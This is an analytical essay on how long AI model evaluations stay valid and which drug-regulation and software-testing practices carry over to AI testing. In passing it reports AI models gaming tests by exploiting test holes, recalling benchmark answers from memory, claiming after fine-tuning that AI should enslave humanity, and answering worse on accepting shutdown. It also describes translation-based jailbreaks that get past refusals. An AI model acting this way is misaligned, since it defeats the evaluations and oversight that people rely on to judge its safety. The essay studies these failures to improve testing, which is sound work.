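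This would be hard to settle the way Alpert, Powell and Pacula did. They could trace the shift to heroin because American death certificates often record the drugs involved, and a national survey asked about OxyContin by name. A hospital whose records are stolen will rarely find out which model the thief used, if any. Developers report some of the misuse they catch, but they can't count the cases they miss or the people who went elsewhere.

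## How long does a test result hold when the model keeps changing?

A capability assessment describes a model at the time of testing. A conclusion that was correct then may be wrong six months later, and this can happen in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's product, under the same name | New weights, a stricter filter, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) | The provider |
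| A customer's version | A bank fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on its own documents | The customer, and the provider if it hosts the training |
| The software around unchanged weights | Somebody writes a scaffold with a better memory | Perhaps only its author |
| The surrounding world | Companies install better defences, or a new hacking tool appears | Anyone who follows the field |

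A developer that retests only when it changes the model will miss the effects of better scaffolds and new hacking tools. Drug regulators and software engineers have both found ways to avoid testing from scratch each time a product changes.

### How a copied drug avoids new trials

When the patent on a drug runs out, other companies can sell copies without repeating the trials that showed it works. They must instead show that their copy is bioequivalent to the original. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood for hours after each dose. The researchers then calculate the peak concentration and the total exposure (the area under the curve of concentration over time). For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy to the original must lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

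This is stricter than it sounds, because a copy that delivered 85% as much of the drug on average would fail if its interval ran from 79% to 91%. A copy that averaged 95%, with an interval from 89% to 101%, would pass.

The method works because a drug's effect depends on its concentration in the blood. If the same active ingredient reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same speed, the body should respond in the same way whichever factory made the tablet. One measurement therefore stands in for all the drug's effects, including those that nobody checked. Regulators ask for other evidence when blood concentration doesn't predict the effect. A skin cream, for example, acts where the patient applies it, so the maker of a copy may have to run a trial in patients.

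Measuring concentration can also miss a harm unrelated to the dose. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug produced in living cells, replaced one of its stabilising ingredients. The drug kept its name and its active protein, but some patients developed antibodies that stopped them making red blood cells. Doctors had reported about 175 cases by April 2004, and researchers still disagree about the exact cause.

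### How engineers check a changed program

After each change to a program, software engineers rerun old tests to check that what worked before still works, a practice called regression testing. Their tools record which lines of code changed. If a programmer edits the function that counts days between dates, she can find every part of the program that uses it, such as payroll and invoicing, and test those parts first. She has little reason to recheck the code that draws the company's logo. If a test fails, she can undo recent changes one at a time until it passes.

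A program can fail even if its code hasn't changed. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 unchanged. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it.

### Why new weights are harder

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) states that changing a model's weights "can change behavior anywhere". It cites work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then made claims such as that AI should enslave humanity. An engineer who chose regression tests by looking at the training data would have tested the model's code and had no reason to ask it about humanity.

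Testers can still rerun all their old tests on the new weights, as many software teams do when their tests are quick. But testers can't safely skip any, and a clean result is weak evidence about abilities the tests don't cover.

Models also have no equivalent of blood concentration. An average benchmark score is not a reliable substitute, because two versions with the same average can differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws. Kaplan encountered this problem in a preliminary run measuring seven aspects of how models tend to behave, in which some individual scores changed but the overall score didn't.

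### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, want to retrain the AI as they collect more data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would normally require a new application to the FDA, but since 2022 American law has let the agency approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their effects.

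Suppose a program finds lung tumours on images from two brands of scanner, and its maker wants to add a third. The maker's FDA-approved plan might require the retrained program to find at least 95% of tumours on images it hasn't seen before from several hospitals, without raising more false alarms. The maker can release the retrained program without a new application only if it passes this test. The FDA may seize devices that depart from an approved plan. It also recommends telling users that a device's performance may change.

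Under these plans, the company reruns tests after each change, as software engineers do, and a regulator has agreed to the pass mark beforehand, as in a drug trial. This is possible because the company can list its changes and the device has a stated medical use. The developer of a general-purpose model may plan to make it better at programming, but can't list everything else that the extra training will alter.

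The pass marks would also have to work differently. Greater accuracy is welcome in a tumour-finding program, so its tests mainly check that it hasn't got worse. Tests for dangerous abilities have to detect when a model has become more capable, so they need a maximum allowed score.

One detail of the American rules would transfer well. A rival company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan must use the version from before the planned changes. This keeps small differences from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten successive checkpoints were 5% better than the last, each gain might look trivial, but the tenth checkpoint would be 63% better than the version testers first assessed. Developers should compare each new checkpoint with the last one that went through a full assessment.

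### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In 2023 many users thought that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

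The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it classified nearly every number as not prime, which is correct about half the time when half the numbers are prime.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied to the first version of the paper, which had used only prime numbers. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. It concluded that OpenAI had changed the model's behavior, but that neither version could really test for primes.

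The revised paper doesn't settle this objection, even though the March version scored 84% on a set that included composite numbers. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the paper's range end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent shortcuts of this kind. The match may be a coincidence, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 had the ability and lost it. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

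The critics argue that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities it displays. Pre-training is long and expensive, and developers don't repeat it for an existing model, but fine-tuning is cheap and frequent. If the critics are right, a measurement of ability should stay accurate for much longer than a measurement of behaviour. That was a reasonable rule in 2023, but it has become less reliable as developers have put far more computing power into the later stages of training, where models practise solving hard problems.

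A model's behaviour can change quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users showing signs of delusional thinking. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 displayed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones when tested through the API, the interface that programmers use. By October, under the same name, the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, with another model as judge, and the August results came from a different benchmark team. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over those two months, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

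A single model name may cover products that behave differently even on the same day. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat product as through the API.

### Three successes and six

Ability may have changed between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, and the later one did so in six of ten. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that abilities can jump without a new model release. Anthropic gave the later checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

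But ten attempts each are too few to tell the checkpoints apart. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear by luck if both were equally good. If the checkpoint made no difference, the nine successes could be arranged among the 20 attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. The earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of these, or 18.5%. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.37.

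Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. To meet that threshold, the later checkpoint would have had to succeed in nine of its ten attempts.

The result isn't evidence that the checkpoints are equally good, either. A 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from about 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

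Showing that two checkpoints are equivalent by the standard for generic drugs would take even more attempts. If both succeeded in exactly 30% of their attempts, AISI would need about 250 attempts with each before the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates fitted between 80% and 125%. Drug companies need only a few dozen volunteers because each volunteer takes both products and a blood concentration provides much more information than a pass or a fail. AISI could get more information from the same attempts by comparing how many steps each checkpoint completed, since an attempt that stops at step 30 currently counts the same as one that stops at step 5.

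Only the later checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which also suggests that it is more capable. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21, which is still weak evidence of a difference. But the three completions show conclusively that the later checkpoint can complete the test, whatever the earlier one could have done with more attempts. AISI was right to revise its estimate of what Mythos Preview can do, even if the model had barely changed.

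### When customers do the training

Customers can also change a model. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. The models then answered questions such as whether they would accept being shut down or would seek more resources than a task required. Llama 3.1 8B's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected at 75% and changed only at 90%.

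When Kaplan then switched off Qwen's reasoning, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A customer who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore be using a model that behaves quite differently from the one that passed the tests.

The method is much like a bioequivalence trial. Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same model, where there should be no difference, to measure how much of the variation is noise. If a comparison between two versions finds no change, the method gives a limit on how large a change it could have missed. Most published comparisons of model versions include neither the noise measurement nor the limit.

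Kaplan's experiment measured tendencies, and fine-tuning affects capability assessments somewhat differently. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. If the original testers used a version that didn't refuse requests, the weaker safety training doesn't invalidate their estimate of the model's abilities, but the developer can no longer rely on refusals to keep those abilities from the public. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and nobody can test in advance for whatever a customer's data might contain.

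### Old weights, new tools

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, scaffolds, tools, methods for choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning. To compare them, it estimates each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the original training would have needed for the same improvement.

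One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing power to train, on tests of factual knowledge. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power, though it used only about 0.1% as much computing power as the model's original training.

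Most of the techniques had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning, when required, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, which may have used benchmarks that favored the technique, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Combining two techniques probably gives less than the product of their gains. Some of the techniques are now routine. Developers train reasoning models to think step by step, for instance, so a competent test already includes that improvement.

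Still, people keep inventing new techniques, and many are cheap enough for a small company or a hobbyist. The developer may not find out, because its own product hasn't changed. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, meaning that developers take precautions before a model's measured abilities reach the dangerous level. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and considered a danger threshold met once the model passed half the tasks.

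### An expiry date

Cryptographers plan for attackers who get better while the product stays the same. They measure the strength of encryption in bits, where each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Guidance from 2020 by NIST, the American standards agency, allows government bodies to keep encrypting data at 112-bit strength until the end of 2030. Setting such a date requires estimating how far the encryption is beyond today's attackers and how quickly they are catching up.

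Testers could calculate an expiry date for a capability assessment in a similar way. Suppose a model can reliably carry out attacks that take a skilled person one hour, and the testers would start to worry at four hours. The safety margin is a factor of four, or two doublings. If the length of attack that people can get from the model doubles every T months, a margin of M lasts T × log₂ M months.

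| Doubling time | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 | Margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 5 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 42 months |

The two shorter doubling times are AISI's estimates for hacking tasks. It estimated 8 months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. But those figures compare each new leading model with earlier ones, so they include improvements in the weights. Progress with unchanged weights should be slower, and the 14 months in the last row is a guess at how much slower.

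Developers could measure how fast an unchanged model's abilities grow in practice, instead of guessing, by keeping old checkpoints and testing them every few months with the newest scaffolds and tools. Drug manufacturers similarly keep samples from each batch until after its expiry date, in case someone needs to retest it.

The calculation also assumes that the first test found everything the model could do. AISI's estimates, for example, come from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. If the first test underestimated a model by a factor of four, a margin of four would be gone from the start.

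Progress is also unlikely to be smooth. A single new scaffold might use up the whole margin in a day, so the expiry date is best understood as the deadline for a retest, with an earlier retest if something important changes.

Changes in the surrounding world can shorten or extend the time a test result holds. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so companies that install good monitoring may be safer than the results suggest. A new hacking tool that the model can operate would make companies less safe. Medicine has a similar problem with antibiotics. The drugs stay the same while bacteria become resistant to them, so hospital laboratories test patient samples to find out which drugs still work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) recommends continued monitoring of medical AI for the same reason, because medical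 practice and patients change after its launch.

### When do developers test again?

Developers' early policies set numerical triggers for new tests. These were usually based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in training methods. Later policies rely more on the developer's judgement.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
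| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2026: a risk report every three to six months, with an additional discussion for significantly more capable public models |
| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute | 2025: new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how people can use a model |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: aimed for every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | 2025: new versions with meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance |

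A compute trigger is easy for a developer to apply, but it misses gains from better scaffolds, which require no training. Anthropic's three-month rule was meant to catch such gains. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, counted in calendar time because it had no better way to measure progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the abilities of the best new models would grow about 1.6-fold in three months and about 2.4-fold in six.

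OpenAI's 2025 trigger covers some changes that a compute threshold would miss, such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model. The European Union's code of practice similarly lists new tools and further training as possible reasons to update a model's risk assessment. Under the code, developers should also generally update the assessments of their most capable models at least every six months.

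The newer triggers are more sensible in principle, because abilities matter more than the computing power that produced them. But the policy requires a closer look only after the developer notices a "material" or "unexpectedly large" gain, so the developer needs some testing to know whether fuller testing is required. Quick automated tests on every checkpoint could detect such gains if they were sensitive enough. But with only ten attempts per checkpoint, a developer whose model went from three successes to six could truthfully report no statistically significant change.

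## Which software-testing practices carry over, and which mislead?

The quick tests a developer runs on every checkpoint are scripted, so they detect only the changes their writers thought to look for. An exploratory tester may find something nobody expected, but others will find it hard to repeat her work. Software researchers have run experiments to see which approach finds more bugs, and at first sight the results conflict.

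### Do testers need a script?

In an experiment published in 2007, Itkonen and colleagues asked 79 software engineering students in Helsinki to test jEdit, an open-source text editor in which the researchers had planted extra bugs. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) gives the details. Each student tested one set of features with a script and another without one, for 90 minutes each. They found slightly more bugs without a script, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). With a script, they filed twice as many false reports, such as duplicates and bugs that didn't exist.

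Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, found a much bigger gap with the same editor. They divided 46 students and 24 professionals into two equal groups, one to explore and one to write and follow test scripts. The exploratory group found more than four times as many bugs. It made 30 reports of the hardest kind of bug, which appears only when three or more inputs combine, and the scripted group made two.

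The table includes a second experiment by Itkonen and Mäntylä, who repeated the 2007 study without a time limit.

| Experiment | Participants | Time to write scripts | Time to test | Bugs per person, exploring | Bugs per person, with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 79 students | 7 hours on average, beforehand | 90 minutes | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| 2013 | 51 students | 14 hours on average, beforehand | No limit; about 5 hours on average | 5.47 | 6.06 |
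| 2014 | 46 students and 24 professionals | Part of the same 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 8.34 | 1.83 |

Afzal and colleagues think the time spent writing scripts probably explains why the 2007 and 2014 experiments disagree, and the results support this. Exploratory testers did about equally well in both, but scripted testers did far worse when they had to write their scripts during the 90 minutes. The experiments therefore agree more than they seem to, and people who explore find about as many bugs as people with scripts, with far less work.

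But each experiment measured only one use of a script. A company that spends seven hours writing a script and runs it on 50 versions of a program has spent about eight minutes per version. AI testers benefit even more, because a computer can give the same tasks to dozens of models without anyone watching.

The 2013 experiment also suggests that different testers find different bugs. A typical student, exploring only half the features without a script, found five or six bugs, but the 51 students together found 40 different ones. Students who explored for longer didn't find more, perhaps because slower testers needed the extra time. A developer that can afford either another month from one red team or a month from a second team should probably hire the second team.

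### What an assessor learns from each

Scripted tests let assessors compare models with each other and with a threshold set in advance. If a developer promises to add safeguards once a model completes half of a fixed set of attacks, the outcome won't depend on how imaginative the testers are.

The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same tasks, which doesn't always happen. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, mostly because some tasks didn't run reliably on the developers' computers. A model that solved 358 of 477 tasks would score 75%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The harness has to be the same too, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

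Exploration can uncover abilities that nobody had thought to test. METR's tasks were meant to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes software, for example, but the transcripts also showed how readily it exploits holes in a test. However, exploration doesn't produce comparable scores. If one red team gets a model to break into a simulated hospital and another team fails with a different model, the difference may come from the teams rather than the models.

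DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique of the 2007 experiment, objects to treating exploratory testing as a technique. Testers can use any technique while exploring, including boundary values, and the explorers in these experiments did. Some teams explore in time-limited sessions, each with a charter (a short statement of what to investigate). The tester keeps a log and discusses it afterwards with whoever leads the testing.

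This practice should work for AI models with little change. A charter might be to find out whether the model can obtain money without human help. If the model does so in an unexpected way, the team can turn that attempt into a scripted task for later models.

Exploration does require testers to recognise what they find. Some of the students in 2007 had trouble recognising bugs even in a text editor. If a model gives a tester without training in biology an unfamiliar method for growing a virus, she can't tell whether the model has a dangerous ability or has made a plausible mistake, so teams that explore dangerous subjects need experts in those subjects.

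### Harms that nobody listed

Automated red-teaming tools now find more failures than human red teams on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that people who therefore consider human red teams dispensable are confusing two jobs. One is searching efficiently within a stated threat model, which automated tools do better than people. The other is expanding the threat model to include kinds of harm that nobody had listed, which a more thorough search of the existing list won't do.

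For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that thieves had almost always exploited programming errors, badly installed equipment and careless bank procedures rather than breaking the mathematics. Researchers from outside the field later found other kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it.

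The FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More precise measurements on the original groups wouldn't have revealed either problem.

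Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in AI testing by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 75 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The model gave no unsafe responses in English. When the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%.

Those 375 prompts are only 75 requests translated five times, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests would. But the difference also appears when each language is considered separately. Even in Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe responses (five), a gap this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time if the model were equally safe in both languages. A more serious weakness is that another small model judged the responses, and no native speakers checked its judgements.

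The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than Gaikwad's argument needs. Every harm was already on HarmBench's list, and a computer did the translating. Automated tools can evidently find such failures once somebody decides to test other languages. That is still a good reason to involve people from the places where a model will be used, which is Gaikwad's main recommendation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a capable AI model could suggest the missing languages or harms itself. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if automated tools starting from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do.

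Gaikwad suggests measuring the two jobs separately, and measuring threat-model expansion by how fast testers find kinds of harm that weren't on the list. That seems sensible. A falling rate would be encouraging, but the rate may also fall because all the testers have the same background and have run out of ideas.

### Why AI tests wear out faster

In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) uses the name "pesticide paradox" for the problem that any method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs it can't find, just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill. "Test suites wear out" because programmers learn from the bugs that the tests reveal and stop making those mistakes. This happens sooner when programmers respond well to the tests.

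Software tests that no longer find new bugs are still useful, because passing them still shows that the program handles the tested cases, and they will catch old bugs that return. An AI test can become misleading, because a model that saw the answers during training can score higher without being any more capable. Volkswagen produced misleading results on purpose when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. With AI models, this can happen by accident, because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the tests.

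This happened to SWE-bench Verified. Each of its tasks describes a problem that programmers have already solved in an open-source project. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks like these without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

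In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed.
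- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single problem, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered them all.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which were only those that o3 had struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

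Some models did pass flawed tasks, which was a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had a parameter with that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

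In an assessment of dangerous abilities, broken tests are usually a worse fault than memorised answers. Broken tests make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. Memorised answers make it look more capable, which is more likely to cause a false alarm.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation five months after it was made. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Both reviews looked only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more broken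 tasks among the rest.

If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score more than about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may pass others by guessing or from memory. The impossible tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro from a larger token budget, since extra tokens won't reveal a requirement that the task leaves out.

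OpenAI now wants experts to write private tests specifically for assessing models. Private tests are much less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. That matters because many mistakes in SWE-bench Verified got past three reviewers per task. Testers could show private tests to a few independent reviewers, then publish the tests after retiring them.

### Fixing a program and retraining a model

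When an engineer fixes a bug, she finds the faulty code, changes it and reruns the test that failed. If her date function treated 1900 as a leap year, the corrected rule for century years will also be right for 1800 and 2100, even if nobody tests them. Patches are sometimes incomplete, as the first one for Shellshock was in 2014. Shellshock was a flaw in a program that runs typed commands on many computers, and researchers found related flaws within days. But they could read the code to see what the patch had missed.

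To stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, a developer usually trains it further on examples of better answers, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. This makes the dangerous answer less likely, and probably similar answers too, but nobody can predict how far the effect will spread.

The Llama model's failures in other languages are what one would expect if its safety training didn't generalize far enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes a likely cause: developers train a model's abilities on far more data than its safety behaviour, so the abilities carry over to unfamiliar prompts more reliably than the refusals do. For example, the model can understand a harmful request in Swahili without having learned to refuse it.

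Further training helps, though. Gaikwad cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers got around GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating requests. The 9.3% for Llama may mean that developers have since fixed much of the problem, although the two experiments used different models and methods.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) borrows the idea of a software patch, which in this case is a short learned prefix added to the model's input. In Llama-3-8B, the patch reduced the rate of toxic output from 85.8% to 23.3%, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed (from 66.0% to 65.9%).

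That is a large improvement, but engineers would not call a bug fixed if it still appeared nearly a quarter of the time. The patch may also affect unrelated subjects. An older model, Llama-2-7B, dropped from 60% to 56% on computer security questions, though a drop that small could be noise.

A fix for one fault can also come with another fault. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that a model that better resists one kind of attack can be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user says.

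Developers can't check a fix just by rerunning the prompt that failed. If they trained the model on that prompt, they have contaminated the prompt, as happened with the SWE-bench tasks, and a good answer reveals little about similar prompts. A red team that finds 100 failures could give the developer 50 for training and keep the rest for testing, along with reworded and translated versions. The two halves should contain different kinds of failure, or the test will be too easy. Developers can also search for related failures before release with tools such as SURF, from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), though attackers could use SURF too.

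A software patch removes the flaw, but a model that has learned to refuse may still have the dangerous ability, even if it refuses every harmful prompt. A developer therefore shouldn't lower its estimate of what the model can do because it refuses.

### Can testers measure coverage?

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. If the tests run 900 of 1,000 lines, coverage is 90%, and the engineer knows which 100 lines are untested. High coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another, but the engineer at least has a complete list of lines to count. Kaner recalls in *Inefficiency and Ineffectiveness of Software Testing* that most testing techniques date from before 1980, when large programs had fewer than 10,000 statements and a tester could read the whole program and trace its main paths. With a language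 model, a single prompt may run nearly all of the code, so line coverage could be close to 100% after one test and reveal almost nothing. Testers could count topics, languages or kinds of harm instead, but there is no agreed list of these, so "90% coverage" would have no clear meaning. Gaikwad proposes that the makers of a benchmark state which languages, legal systems and settings it covers and which it leaves out. This wouldn't give a percentage, but it would help users see what is missing.

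The table sets out what each practice needs in order to work, including two from earlier sections.

| Practice | What it assumes | Does this hold for AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Using scripted tests to compare models | Every model gets the same valid tasks under equivalent conditions | Yes, if testers check the tasks and report any differences in tasks or harness |
| Exploratory testing | Testers recognise an important result when they see one | Yes, if they know the subject well |
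| Automated search within a threat model | The list of harms is complete | Probably not, so people also need to look for missing harms |
| Reusing a set of tests | The answers haven't influenced the thing tested | Often not for public tests; more likely for private ones |
| Rerunning a failed test to check a fix | The fix removes the cause of the failure | No; testers need related prompts that the developer didn't train on |
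| Sorting inputs into equivalence classes | The system handles every input in a class the same way | No; even a change of format can alter the response |
| Choosing regression tests by what changed | A change affects only the parts that depend on it | No; testers should rerun everything |
| Measuring coverage | There is an agreed list of things to cover | No; testers can only state what they included |

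## Can a controlled trial measure how much a model helps someone do harm?

Neither scripted nor exploratory tests show what a person could do with a model's answers. The person may be unable to follow good instructions, or may notice the mistake in bad ones. Doctors need to know what a drug does for patients as well as in a test tube, so medicine uses controlled trials. AI researchers have borrowed this method to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

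In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, just as a drug trial's comparison group may get the existing treatment. The researchers also decide beforehand which result, called the endpoint, will count. They can learn from the result without understanding the model's network, which is why trials of opaque systems appealed to London.

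### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They used harmless substitutes to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

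The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. Participants in both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no teacher and no written procedures.

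The preregistered endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading them, so the graders didn't know who had used a model. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

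There were weaker signs that the models helped. In one task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That second comparison is less convincing because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and because the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. But for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step.

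After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but the data are also consistent with no help.

Test scores had suggested a larger effect than the trial found. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

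### How much could the trial have missed?

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If those rates had been right, 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected from the pilot tests, and only nine people finished.

If the models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers' test would have reached significance only about three times in ten with groups of this size. The researchers estimated a similar power, about 36%, for a doubling of the odds. Five people finished without a model, so 13 would have had to finish with one for the difference to be significant. Detecting a doubling of the rate 80% of the time would have required roughly 280 people in each group. The trial also had no positive control, such as a group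 with a human tutor, to establish its assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect a real effect.

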